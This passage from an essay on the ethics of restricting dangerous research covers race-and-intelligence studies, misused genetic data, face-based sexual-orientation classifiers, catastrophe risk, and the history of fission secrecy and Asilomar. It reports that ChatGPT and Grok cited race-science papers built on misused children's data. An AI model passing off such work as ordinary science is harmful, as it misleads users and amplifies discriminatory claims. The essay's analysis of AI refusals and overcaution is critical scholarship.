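Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin objected in a 2007 paper, which Eigi summarises, that if only conscientious scientists act on Kitcher's argument, they leave the field to everyone else. Kitcher replied that sometimes nobody would take up the abandoned work, and that in other cases careful scientists could still expose the mistakes in it. But exposing a mistake may require new data, and he wants careful scientists to avoid collecting data on group differences. In *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, Aikin and Talisse point out that his rule covers even research that promises to debunk racist and sexist views. They add that research programmes need years of commitment from people in different fields and places, so a duty to stop whenever a society became more prejudiced would make them hard to plan. They prefer norms for how scientists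 communicate controversial findings.

Cordero (2005), in *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry*, finds several of the premises unconvincing, given how beliefs work in modern natural science and what inquiry does for people who know they may be mistaken. This is a fair challenge to the idea that bias always prevails. The pattern Kitcher describes includes repeated corrections, each of which required research.

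Eigi's own solution builds on Helen Longino's view that scientists with different assumptions can expose one another's errors. Eigi lists assumptions that the suspect research depends on, including that a person's biology directly explains their achievements and that their abilities can develop only so far. Critics can challenge these openly, and if the researchers don't respond, other scientists can refuse to count their claims as knowledge. Eigi borrows an example of successful correction from Kitcher. When most primatologists were men, they concentrated on aggression between males. As more women joined the field, they noticed a wider range of behaviour and proposed new hypotheses.

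This approach avoids a ban and keeps good critics at work, but it is slow, and it corrects scientists rather than the public. Hicks adds that hereditarians can always claim to have answered their critics and accuse their opponents of refusing to listen, which turns the matter into a technical dispute that few outsiders can follow. Hicks also thinks the approach misses the main objection to racist science, which is that it is racist.

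Hicks would instead raise the burden of proof. Funders, journals and conference organisers already choose what to support, and they could demand a stronger case for research that is likely to do harm. Unlike a ban, this burden can vary with the expected harm. Hicks would set a lower standard for research designed to critically test racist claims, because it carries less risk. The risk is probably lower, but if funders appear to set the standard according to the answer they hope for, they will confirm the suspicion of concealment that Kitcher feared.

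### What the evidence can show at present

Scientists who disagree about research on genes and behaviour have already supported a version of the higher standard. Hicks describes a 2023 consensus report by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, who included both supporters and critics of that research. They all recommended that, without a compelling justification, researchers should not use genetic data to compare racial, ethnic or ancestry groups on sensitive traits, and that funders and journals should not support such comparisons. Some members regarded the pursuit of knowledge as an absolute freedom but still agreed, because no existing method can give valid answers for complex traits of this kind. Others also wanted researchers to show that the benefits outweighed the risks, and some thought that no justification would ever be good enough.

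*Heritability* is the share of the differences among people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences. A trait can be highly heritable within two groups even when the difference between the groups has nothing to do with genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin popularized an example in which a gardener scatters a handful of mixed seed over rich soil and another over poor soil. Every plant in a plot has the same soil, so the differences in height within each plot are genetic, but the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

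The Behavior Genetics Association's *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025) adds that racial categories do not map accurately onto genetic differences, and that genetic differences are much larger among individuals within a population than between populations. Genetic scores that predict a trait in one group can give different results in another because of technical faults or differences in environment. The field's professional association therefore says it is scientifically invalid to use the field's results to argue for innate group differences. This is better evidence than Kitcher had in 2001 for his condition that the research will be indecisive, and a researcher can accept it without accepting the rest of his argument.

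Cofnas (2020), in *Research on group differences in intelligence*, argues that avoiding the research can itself do harm. If genes did explain part of the differences, policies that assume otherwise might fail, and societies would be unprepared for the moral consequences. Those harms would then be real, but research can reduce them only if it can show whether genes play a part. A study that can't separate genes from environment would give governments a false sense that they knew.

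Better methods may change this, and it is already hard to say where dangerous research begins. Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) discusses an April 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues, who studied how natural selection had changed gene frequencies in West Eurasia over ten thousand years. They reported in one sentence of the abstract that combinations of genes that predict cognitive test scores in people today had become more common. Advocates of race science now cite ancient DNA, although the newsletter argues that the evidence counts against them by geneticists' own standards. A rule against comparing racial groups would not have covered the study, and a rule broad enough to cover it would have stopped much work on disease and human history.

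### Kourany's case for stronger limits

The philosopher Janet Kourany argues for the kind of official limits that Kitcher rejects. In *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020), a collection edited with Martin Carrier, Kourany treats the problem as a conflict between scientists' right to do research and other people's right to equality, and looks for cases where governments or scientists have settled similar conflicts. Since 1974, American law has required ethics boards to protect research subjects, and since 1993 it has required publicly funded medical studies to include women and minorities. After scientists made or rebuilt dangerous viruses in the early 2000s, journals and government advisers introduced reviews that weigh a study's harms against its benefits. Kourany proposes similar reviews for social science, with a national advisory board that would include advocates for racial,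 ethnic and gender groups.

Kourany argues that a limit on comparing groups would not censor particular conclusions, because it would exclude the question whatever the answer. She expects critics to reply that comparisons are harmless in themselves, since white Americans are rarely upset to hear that Asians score higher on IQ tests. These critics would say that racism, not the research, is to blame when similar comparisons hurt black Americans. Kourany agrees that context matters but finds this reply unconvincing. The danger of virus research also depends on context, including the existence of terrorists, and scientists accept limits on it. She thinks the harm from group comparisons is milder than a serious illness but affects far more people and has lasted for centuries.

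The comparison with viruses is weaker than it looks. A dangerous virus can infect people whatever anyone believes about it, but a claim about intelligence does harm by persuading people, and governments have much weaker grounds for protecting citizens from persuasion than from infection. The two older laws regulate how scientists choose and treat their research subjects, but leave scientists free to ask any question they like. Kitcher's objection to bans also applies to an official board that could stop a study, especially if its members served as advocates for the groups concerned.

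Kourany's evidence of harm is also open to dispute. It comes largely from experiments on *stereotype threat*, in which people do worse on a test after being reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. In one experiment, women who read that genes explain women's underachievement in mathematics then did worse on a mathematics test. Later results have been less consistent. Paulette Flore and colleagues (2018) published their plan in advance, tested about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school students, and found no overall effect of stereotype threat on girls' mathematics scores. Public claims that people are inferior can still hurt them, but the size of this effect is too uncertain to justify a national system of restrictions.

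Kourany acknowledges that arguments over group differences led to the discovery of the Flynn effect, the steady rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next, which biology alone cannot explain. James Flynn, after whom it is named, asked critics whether they really wished that 34 years of work on the subject, for and against, had never been done. Kourany replies that the same scientists might have done more for equality by studying something else. Nobody can check what they would have found, so this reply is hard to weigh against actual discoveries.

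### The misuse of children's data

A recent case tests Kitcher's low expectations of scientists' consciences. McIntire (2026) reported in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that an international group of fringe researchers had obtained children's data from American studies and used it to argue that white people are intellectually superior. One source was the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has collected brain scans, genetic data and test results from more than 10,000 young people. According to the ABCD Study's *What happened that led to the New York Times article of 1/24/2026?*, the researchers gave misleading information when they requested the data, and their reports were inaccurate. Nobody released the children's names or addresses.

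The researchers broke the terms on which they got the data, and, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *It's Time to Safeguard Genomic Data* (2026) argues, they violated a basic expectation of the families who had contributed it. That was wrong regardless of Kitcher's argument, and even somebody who thinks every question should be open can condemn it as a breach of consent. Controls on access are therefore much easier to defend than controls on questions, but they have to work. The New York Times found that since 2007 data from genetic collections run by the National Institutes of Health had been wrongly released, misused or left open to theft at least 63 times, and that the agency relied heavily on researchers' promises.

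Kitcher had predicted this reaction. The National Association of Scholars, a conservative American academic group, called the response an "activist outcry to censor such data". Meanwhile, posts that drew on the papers got millions of views on social media and white nationalist message boards. ChatGPT and Grok, the AI system on the social network X, cited some of the papers when people asked about race and intelligence. Grok referred users to the research more than two dozen times in January 2026 alone.

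### Reading sexual orientation from faces

An AI system can also be the research instrument. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, of Stanford University, released a study of photographs that white Americans had posted on a dating website. They ran the pictures through existing face-recognition software and trained a simple statistical model on the output. Given one picture of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model correctly identified which man was gay 81 per cent of the time. The figure for women was 71 per cent. Human judges scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women.

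Many people overread this result, taking it to mean that a computer could tell who was gay. Choosing between two men when exactly one is gay is much easier than picking gay men out of a crowd. Suppose a test correctly classified 81 per cent of both gay and straight men. Among 1,000 men of whom 50 were gay, it would correctly label about 40 gay men but also label about 180 straight men as gay, so more than four out of five of the men it labelled gay would be straight.

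Wang and Kosinski thought the results fitted a theory about how hormones before birth affect the face. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov replied in 2018 with a survey of 8,000 Americans, in which gay and straight people differed in everyday habits such as wearing glasses or make-up, growing a beard and choosing a camera angle for a selfie. The model may therefore have learned how people present themselves on dating sites, and its success is weak evidence about biology.

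The political asymmetry is plain here. Gay sex is a crime in dozens of countries, and a family or police force that believes in the method could use it to persecute people, most of whom the method would have labelled wrongly. A finding that faces reveal nothing would have attracted little attention and helped almost nobody. But Wang and Kosinski said they published to warn people that widely available tools already threatened their privacy, and such a warning could benefit gay people by leading to tighter rules on collections of photographs. Kitcher's argument therefore counts less clearly against the study than against research on race and intelligence. Wang and Kosinski could have given much of the warning with less risk if they had first tested whether grooming explained the result and had made false labels as prominent as the 81 per cent figure.

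### What should an AI system do?

AI makes weak studies of this sort easier to produce. A person with a public dataset and a coding agent can now run hundreds of comparisons without understanding any of them, and some will look impressive by chance. Something similar may already have happened in health research. Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted papers that used data from one large American health survey to link a single factor to a single condition. They found about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 from January to early October 2024. They suspected that businesses selling ready-made papers were using AI, though the count alone can't establish that.

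AI also makes weak studies easier to refute, since the same agent can rerun an analysis, look for other explanations and find mistakes in the code. That would shorten the painstaking work that came before each correction in Kitcher's history. But critics need access to the data, and a quick refutation helps little if few people read it. Finding out which effect is larger would require measuring how many people misleading papers and their corrections each reached.

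AI could change the argument more by changing how the public reads evidence. In the example with invented numbers, misreading accounted for 8 of the 9 units of expected loss. If AI systems explained indecisive evidence well enough to halve the chance of misreading it, the expected loss would fall to 5. A study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) gives some reason to hope that they could. After people discussed with an AI system a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief fell by about a fifth on average and stayed lower for at least two months. But most conspiracy theories are plainly false, and it may be harder to persuade someone that a question is still open. An AI system that cited the misused children's data as ordinary science would raise the expected loss.

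Kitcher's objection to bans applies to many AI refusals. Like a refusal, withdrawing public funding doesn't stop anyone's research, yet he expected it to backfire too. A teenager who asks an AI system whether races differ in intelligence and gets no answer may draw the same conclusion as the child in his example. The system would do better to explain what heritability means, why current methods cannot answer the genetic question and what has happened to earlier claims. An experiment could test this by giving some people a refusal and others an explanation, then comparing how their beliefs change.

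Requests to produce something new call for more caution. If a user wants a new genetic comparison of racial groups, the system can apply the standard that Meyer and colleagues agreed on and ask how the design would separate genes from environment. If the user has no answer, the system can decline to present the output as a finding about innate differences and still help them check a published claim. It has a stronger reason to refuse to build a tool that labels strangers as gay, because a persecutor could act on the labels. When it refuses, it should also say that the labels would usually be wrong, so that the refusal does not imply the method works.

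## How should a small chance of catastrophe be weighed?

A claim about group differences can do harm as soon as people believe it, while a technical answer about a dangerous virus will almost always do no harm. In the worst case, though, that answer could help someone kill millions of people. The standard way to compare an unlikely disaster with a smaller, likelier benefit is to multiply the size of each by its probability, which gives its *expected value*. By this test, a company should withhold help if the added probability of a catastrophe, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the benefit people would lose.

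Suppose an AI company must decide whether its system will help with one kind of question about infectious disease. Over a year, the help would save 300 lives by speeding up research, but it would also add 1 in 100,000 to the chance that someone causes a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That added risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, so the company should help. If the added risk were 1 in 10,000, it would amount to 1,000 expected deaths, and the company should refuse. The break-even point is 3 in 100,000.

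Nobody can measure such a risk that precisely. Uplift studies can't show how many people want to cause a pandemic or how many of them would succeed. Johnson (2022) argues in *Uncertain Risks* that regulators can often reduce uncertainty in other fields, but that this is especially hard in experimental science, because the purpose of an experiment is to go beyond what people already know. Johnson uses an extreme case, the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole that swallows the Earth. A company whose AI system searches for new results has the same difficulty, because it can't list the dangers of a discovery that nobody has made.

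The test is still useful because a company can calculate the break-even point and check whether every plausible estimate falls on the same side of it. If honest users would lose very little from a refusal, say one life a year, the company should refuse at any added risk above 1 in 10 million. If the help would save 30,000 lives, the company should give it unless the added risk is above 3 in 1,000. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred could still agree about both cases, so the inability to measure the added risk matters most in cases between these two.

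Expected value also treats 100 certain deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths as equally bad. People don't usually think about losses this way. Sunstein (2003) observes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A company with the same attitude might count each death in a catastrophe as four. The 100 expected deaths would then count as 400, and the company would refuse.

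*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight. Some people dislike acting on unknown probabilities. Others think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are known, which the paper considers the better reason. Measuring the risk would remove the first reason but not the second. Part of the extra weight is easy to justify, since a huge pandemic would overwhelm hospitals and governments and cause further deaths, but a careful estimate of the harm would already include those deaths. Any weight beyond that means letting, say, 300 people die to avoid 100 expected deaths, which is hard to justify to the people who would die.

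### When the answer is available elsewhere

Critics of refusals often point out that an attacker could find the same information elsewhere, but an honest user could too. If a textbook contains the answer, the AI system adds less harm by giving it, but also less benefit. The table starts from the case in which the company should refuse, with 1,000 expected deaths and 300 lives saved, and assumes that harm and benefit fall in proportion to the number of people who can manage without the system.

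| Attackers with a substitute | Honest users with a substitute | Expected deaths added | Lives saved | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,000 | 300 | Refuse |
| 90% | 90% | 100 | 30 | Refuse |
| 90% | 50% | 100 | 150 | Help |

If attackers and honest users find substitutes equally easily, the expected deaths and the lives saved fall by the same proportion, and the decision stays the same. It changes only if one group finds them more easily. The difference can also favour refusal. At the lower risk of 1 in 100,000, where the company should normally help, suppose that half the attackers and 90 per cent of the honest users have a substitute. The system then adds 50 expected deaths and saves 30 lives.

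Refusing a question probably hinders a lone attacker more than a professional microbiologist, because the microbiologist can openly ask a colleague or supervisor, while the attacker has to hide the question's purpose. But a government weapons programme has its own experts, and a student at a poorly funded university may have nobody to ask. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain most from a publication because they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The substitution argument, that attackers who are refused can get the answer elsewhere, is therefore strong when the likely attackers are states and weak when they are moderately skilled individuals. Even attackers who could eventually find the answer may save time by asking an AI system.

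If nearly everyone has a substitute, both the harm and the benefit are close to zero. The decision can then depend on smaller considerations, such as the cost of running a filter and the irritation of users who are refused something they could look up.

A company shouldn't decide that refusing is pointless just because another company will soon provide the answer. Researchers use the same argument about publishing, and Shevlane and Dafoe think they should ignore it and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten companies could each justify helping by pointing to the other nine. This is good advice until an open-weight model gives a reliable answer. After that, refusing can't make the answer unavailable, and companies should treat it like information in a textbook.

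### Better safe than sorry

When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, some people rely on a *precautionary principle*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. The weaker comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. Under this version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The stronger version comes from about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with it.

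The weak version of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute. An AI company shouldn't fail to act just because nobody has proved that its system could help cause a pandemic. But this doesn't settle how much help the company should withhold. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to more research, better evidence to a public warning, and strong evidence to regulation. An AI company could similarly start with tests, then monitor some conversations, and refuse requests only when the evidence of danger is good.

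Philosophers often express the strong version as a rule called *maximin*, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. As a general rule, it is much too cautious. Suppose one option gives 7 units of benefit if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another gives 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if there is a 99 per cent chance that things will go well. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued in 2006 that the rule makes sense only under four conditions:

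- The decision-makers have no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.
- The threats are realistic.

These conditions, like the human right to science, favour narrow refusals over broad ones. Honest people lose little if an AI withholds instructions for making a virus more dangerous, but a refusal to discuss viruses at all would fail the second condition, because people care a great deal about the vaccines and treatments they would lose. That loss makes the guaranteed minimum of the cautious option much worse than it first appears.

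Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that precautions create risks of their own, so the principle forbids them too. A government that demands long tests of every new drug protects people from dangerous drugs, but some patients die while they wait for good ones. If it bans nuclear power, people may burn more coal. When the United States planned stricter limits on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would close local water systems and leave people to dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. AI refusals can also backfire if they drive users to a system with weaker safeguards and no monitoring. If research could either cause or prevent a pandemic, helping and refusing both have a worst case of millions of deaths, so maximin, which compares only worst cases, gives no reason to prefer either.

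Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give clear advice only because people focus on some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An attack planned with an AI system would be widely reported, but nobody could identify the patients who died because a refusal delayed a treatment.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong version as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Putting that burden on companies makes them study the risks of their products. This works better for releasing an AI model than for answering a question, since a company can pay for months of tests but a user can't prove that they have no bad intentions. But Sunstein's objection still applies to the standard of proof. If a company had to prove that a model could never contribute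 to a disaster, it could not release any useful model, and people whom the model might have saved would die.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

All these calculations assume that catastrophe remains unlikely. Nick Bostrom, who catalogued information hazards, has also considered what would happen if a discovery made it almost certain. His *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

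Nuclear weapons were a grey ball partly because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, and that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade colleagues not to publish, he would have had to explain why, which would have spread the secret further. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the students it expelled would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly.

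Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is organised very differently. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He calls the world's present organisation the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve their shared problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

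Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, refusals by AI companies won't be enough. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap", because somebody else can rediscover the information. He also estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from an easy weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain by a factor of about 10,000. Changing the number of attackers by a factor of two would therefore rarely determine whether civilisation was devastated. A refusal that stopped half of all attackers would reduce the risk just as little.

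Bostrom thinks general protection would require governments to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watches for suspicious activity. At about $140 a person each year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could have very serious drawbacks but says almost nothing about them, because he thinks they are already well known. They could be reason enough to reject the system, since a government that can watch everyone can also crush all opposition, and some of the people it oppressed might become willing to cause mass destruction.

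The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage, and has not seen a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. Hanson also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say hard cases make bad law. The lack of a past trend is weak evidence against a single sudden discovery, which might give no warning. But someone who wants to restrict a particular field needs a reason to expect a catastrophic discovery there, and the vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't provide one.

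Bostrom's more practical proposal is *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, a vaccine is much more useful if it comes before a new disease than after. The proposal assumes that people can partly predict whether an invention will be dangerous, so Bostrom gives the balls in his metaphor different textures that hint at their colours. Some cases are fairly clear. Cheaper ways to enrich uranium would make nuclear weapons easier to build and electricity only slightly cheaper, while better monitoring of disease outbreaks is mostly protective. An AI company could therefore help freely with monitoring and decline to help with enrichment, even if it expected its refusal to delay others by only a few years.

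### Ten laboratories and one secret

The decision to release dangerous information rarely belongs to one person. Suppose ten laboratories have each found the same result, and disclosing it would do more harm than good. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging disclosure to be safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one discloses the result is about 65 per cent.

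Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of $N$ people has a probability $p$ of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is $1-(1-p)^N$. With twenty laboratories and $p = 0.1$, it is 88 per cent. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the goods' value. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

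Giving every laboratory a veto creates the opposite problem, because a single laboratory can then block a disclosure that would do good. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging such a disclosure dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will block it. Both problems can affect AI systems. The most permissive company decides whether a user gets an answer when the user can choose among ten systems, whereas the most cautious would decide if all ten companies had to agree before any of them answered.

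A majority vote does much better. The odds of six or more of the ten laboratories making the same mistake are about 1 in 7,000. This assumes their errors are independent, which is optimistic for AI companies that hire from the same universities and consult the same advisers. If they all relied on one mistaken report, a vote would not help. Bostrom and colleagues add that the choice of voters can also bias the result, because a vote among the organisations able to do something dangerous leaves out those that thought it unwise and never developed the ability.

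Laboratories that can't consult each other can still correct for the curse. Each can ask whether it would still disclose a result if all the others had studied it and decided not to. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious people should be in a simple model where mistakes in judging a project's value are typically as large as the real differences in value between projects. A person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever a project seems better than nothing, but if four people could each go ahead, each should do so only if the project seems at least one standard deviation better than nothing.

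Such deference would also have stopped some admirable people. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this admission against their argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were perhaps so obedient to authority that a push towards independence did them good. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they need that push less. The reply is plausible for a laboratory with a new pathogen but weaker for an employee who exposes a company's misconduct, because the colleagues who would vote against disclosure may be protecting themselves.

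### When publishing helps the defenders

Some information helps people protect themselves more than it helps attackers. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this depends on whether attackers and defenders would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It also depends on how many people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after an argument about GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false news. Critics of the staged release argued for openness by comparing AI to computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Publishing flaws works in software because attackers can often find them anyway, programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic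 updates deliver it to users. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete defence was to replace the whole lock system. Scientists still have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that nobody should assume AI research resembles software in this respect.

Their analysis covers only misuse and protection against it, so research that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing for its other benefits. When the probability is unknown, their analysis and the expected-value test together suggest considering how severe the harm could be, whether people could reverse it, whether a defence exists, and how long that defence would take to deploy.

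| | Flaw in a popular app | Flaw in master-key locks | Way to make a virus more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually limited, occasionally very large | Burglaries, one building at a time | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Reversibility | Partial: lost data may be recoverable, but stolen secrets are not | Owners can replace most stolen goods | None for the dead, and very little once the virus spreads |
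| Defence | Usually a software update | New locks | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment, sometimes nothing |
| Time to deploy | Days or weeks | Years | Months at best |

Severity affects how much harm a catastrophe would do, while a quick and effective defence makes one less likely. Reversibility also matters, because a company can reverse a refusal later but can't make people forget an answer it has already given. Waiting is therefore more valuable when the company expects to learn something soon, such as the result of a test. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people may die in the meantime for lack of a treatment.

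The time a defence takes matters only in comparison with the time an attack takes. If attackers could use a discovery six months after publication and defenders needed eighteen months to protect the public, immediate publication would leave people exposed for a year. AI may widen this gap in medicine. Google DeepMind's *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that AI is making scientific ideas cost almost nothing to produce while physical tests stay slow and expensive, and that a promising new drug may still need a decade of clinical trials. Attackers also have to do slow physical work, but they don't have to show that their product is safe. In the example, telling only the defenders for the first year would close the gap unless somebody else released the discovery, which would be likely if ten laboratories already had it.

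## Has restraint in science worked before?

Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope argued in 2009 that laws forbidding research usually fail and may do harm. Lawmakers often misunderstand what they regulate. In 2004, for example, Mendocino County, California, banned genetically modified crops with a measure that defined DNA as a protein. Scientists can also move abroad to avoid a ban, and countries rarely agree on a common rule. Every government that took a public position at the United Nations opposed cloning babies, but they couldn't agree on a ban because some also wanted to outlaw cloning for medical research. Outdated laws are also hard to change. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. It did not amend the law until 1996, long after scientists had realised that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses.

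Marchant and Pope would accept narrow bans to guard against the most severe risks, but otherwise they prefer professional codes, voluntary standards and limits on publication. Five well-known episodes show how both kinds of restraint have worked.

### Fission

In January 1939 physicists learned that two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard saw that if each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their measurements of those neutrons. Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, reluctantly agreed, and leading British physicists were willing to help. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused. His group reported in March that fission released neutrons, and in April it reported roughly how many. The Americans then published too. Also in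 April, German scientists wrote to two branches of their government about the military uses of uranium.

Szilard tried again in 1940, after war had begun in Europe, and this time the secrecy held. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee of scientists, and American journal editors sent it papers on uranium before printing them. Authors whose papers it withheld could publish them after the war with the original date, so they kept the credit for their discoveries. One important paper on a new element still appeared in June 1940, and the British protested. After that the journals printed very little on the subject until August 1945, when the United States released an official account of the atomic bomb.

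The 1940 scheme to keep uranium research secret needed the help of a few American journal editors, whereas the 1939 attempt had needed every rival laboratory in three countries to agree. The 1940 scheme may also have affected the war. Fermi's team had found that graphite, which was fairly cheap, would work in a reactor, and kept the result secret. German physicists, misled by a faulty measurement, chose heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German project, which had other problems.

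Secrecy about fission research also gave the Soviet Union a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies found out far more, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb by a few years at most.

### Secret from birth

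After the war, Congress replaced voluntary silence with law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design or make nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government declassifies it. The rule covers even a design that someone works out alone from library books, so it is one of the few American laws that restrict ideas the government had no part in producing.

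In 1979 the US government tried to enforce the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. The magazine planned to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the explanation together from public sources, interviews and visits to factories. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the article. He reasoned that a mistaken ban would damage free speech, but that mistakenly allowing the article might help bring about a nuclear war. His reasoning was close to maximin, since he compared the worst outcomes and gave little weight to how likely they were.

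While the magazine appealed, a researcher found similar information in government reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. In September Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, published a letter with much of the same information in a Wisconsin newspaper. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November. The ban had lasted six months, cost the magazine a great deal in legal fees and made an obscure article famous, and the lawsuit gave people reason to think Morland had got something important right. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, and the rule remains in force.

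The law has lasted eighty years, but it has probably done little to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and within three years they had a credible design. Controls on plutonium and enriched uranium have probably prevented more bombs than secrecy has.

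### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing *recombinant DNA*. Some worried that an ordinary gut bacterium could become dangerous if it carried the wrong gene. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Nobody is known to have broken this *moratorium* (an agreed pause in a line of research, usually until stated conditions are met). In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume nearly all the work, with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

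The agreement did not stay purely voluntary for long. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on it. NIH (2026) describes compliance as a condition of its funding. In the years after 1976, the agency relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes red tape for low-risk research.

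The moratorium before Asilomar delayed biologists' experiments by seven months, and they then worked for several years under precautions that were stricter than necessary. James Watson later regretted signing Berg's letter, which had called for the moratorium. If the experiments were never very dangerous, the moratorium prevented little harm, though nobody could have known that in 1974. But it may have saved the field from harsher laws, which members of Congress were considering.

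Scientists gave up fairly little by observing the moratorium, because it was short and they expected to go back to work. The meeting dealt with accidents but left out weapons, and critics complained that scientists were judging their own case.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

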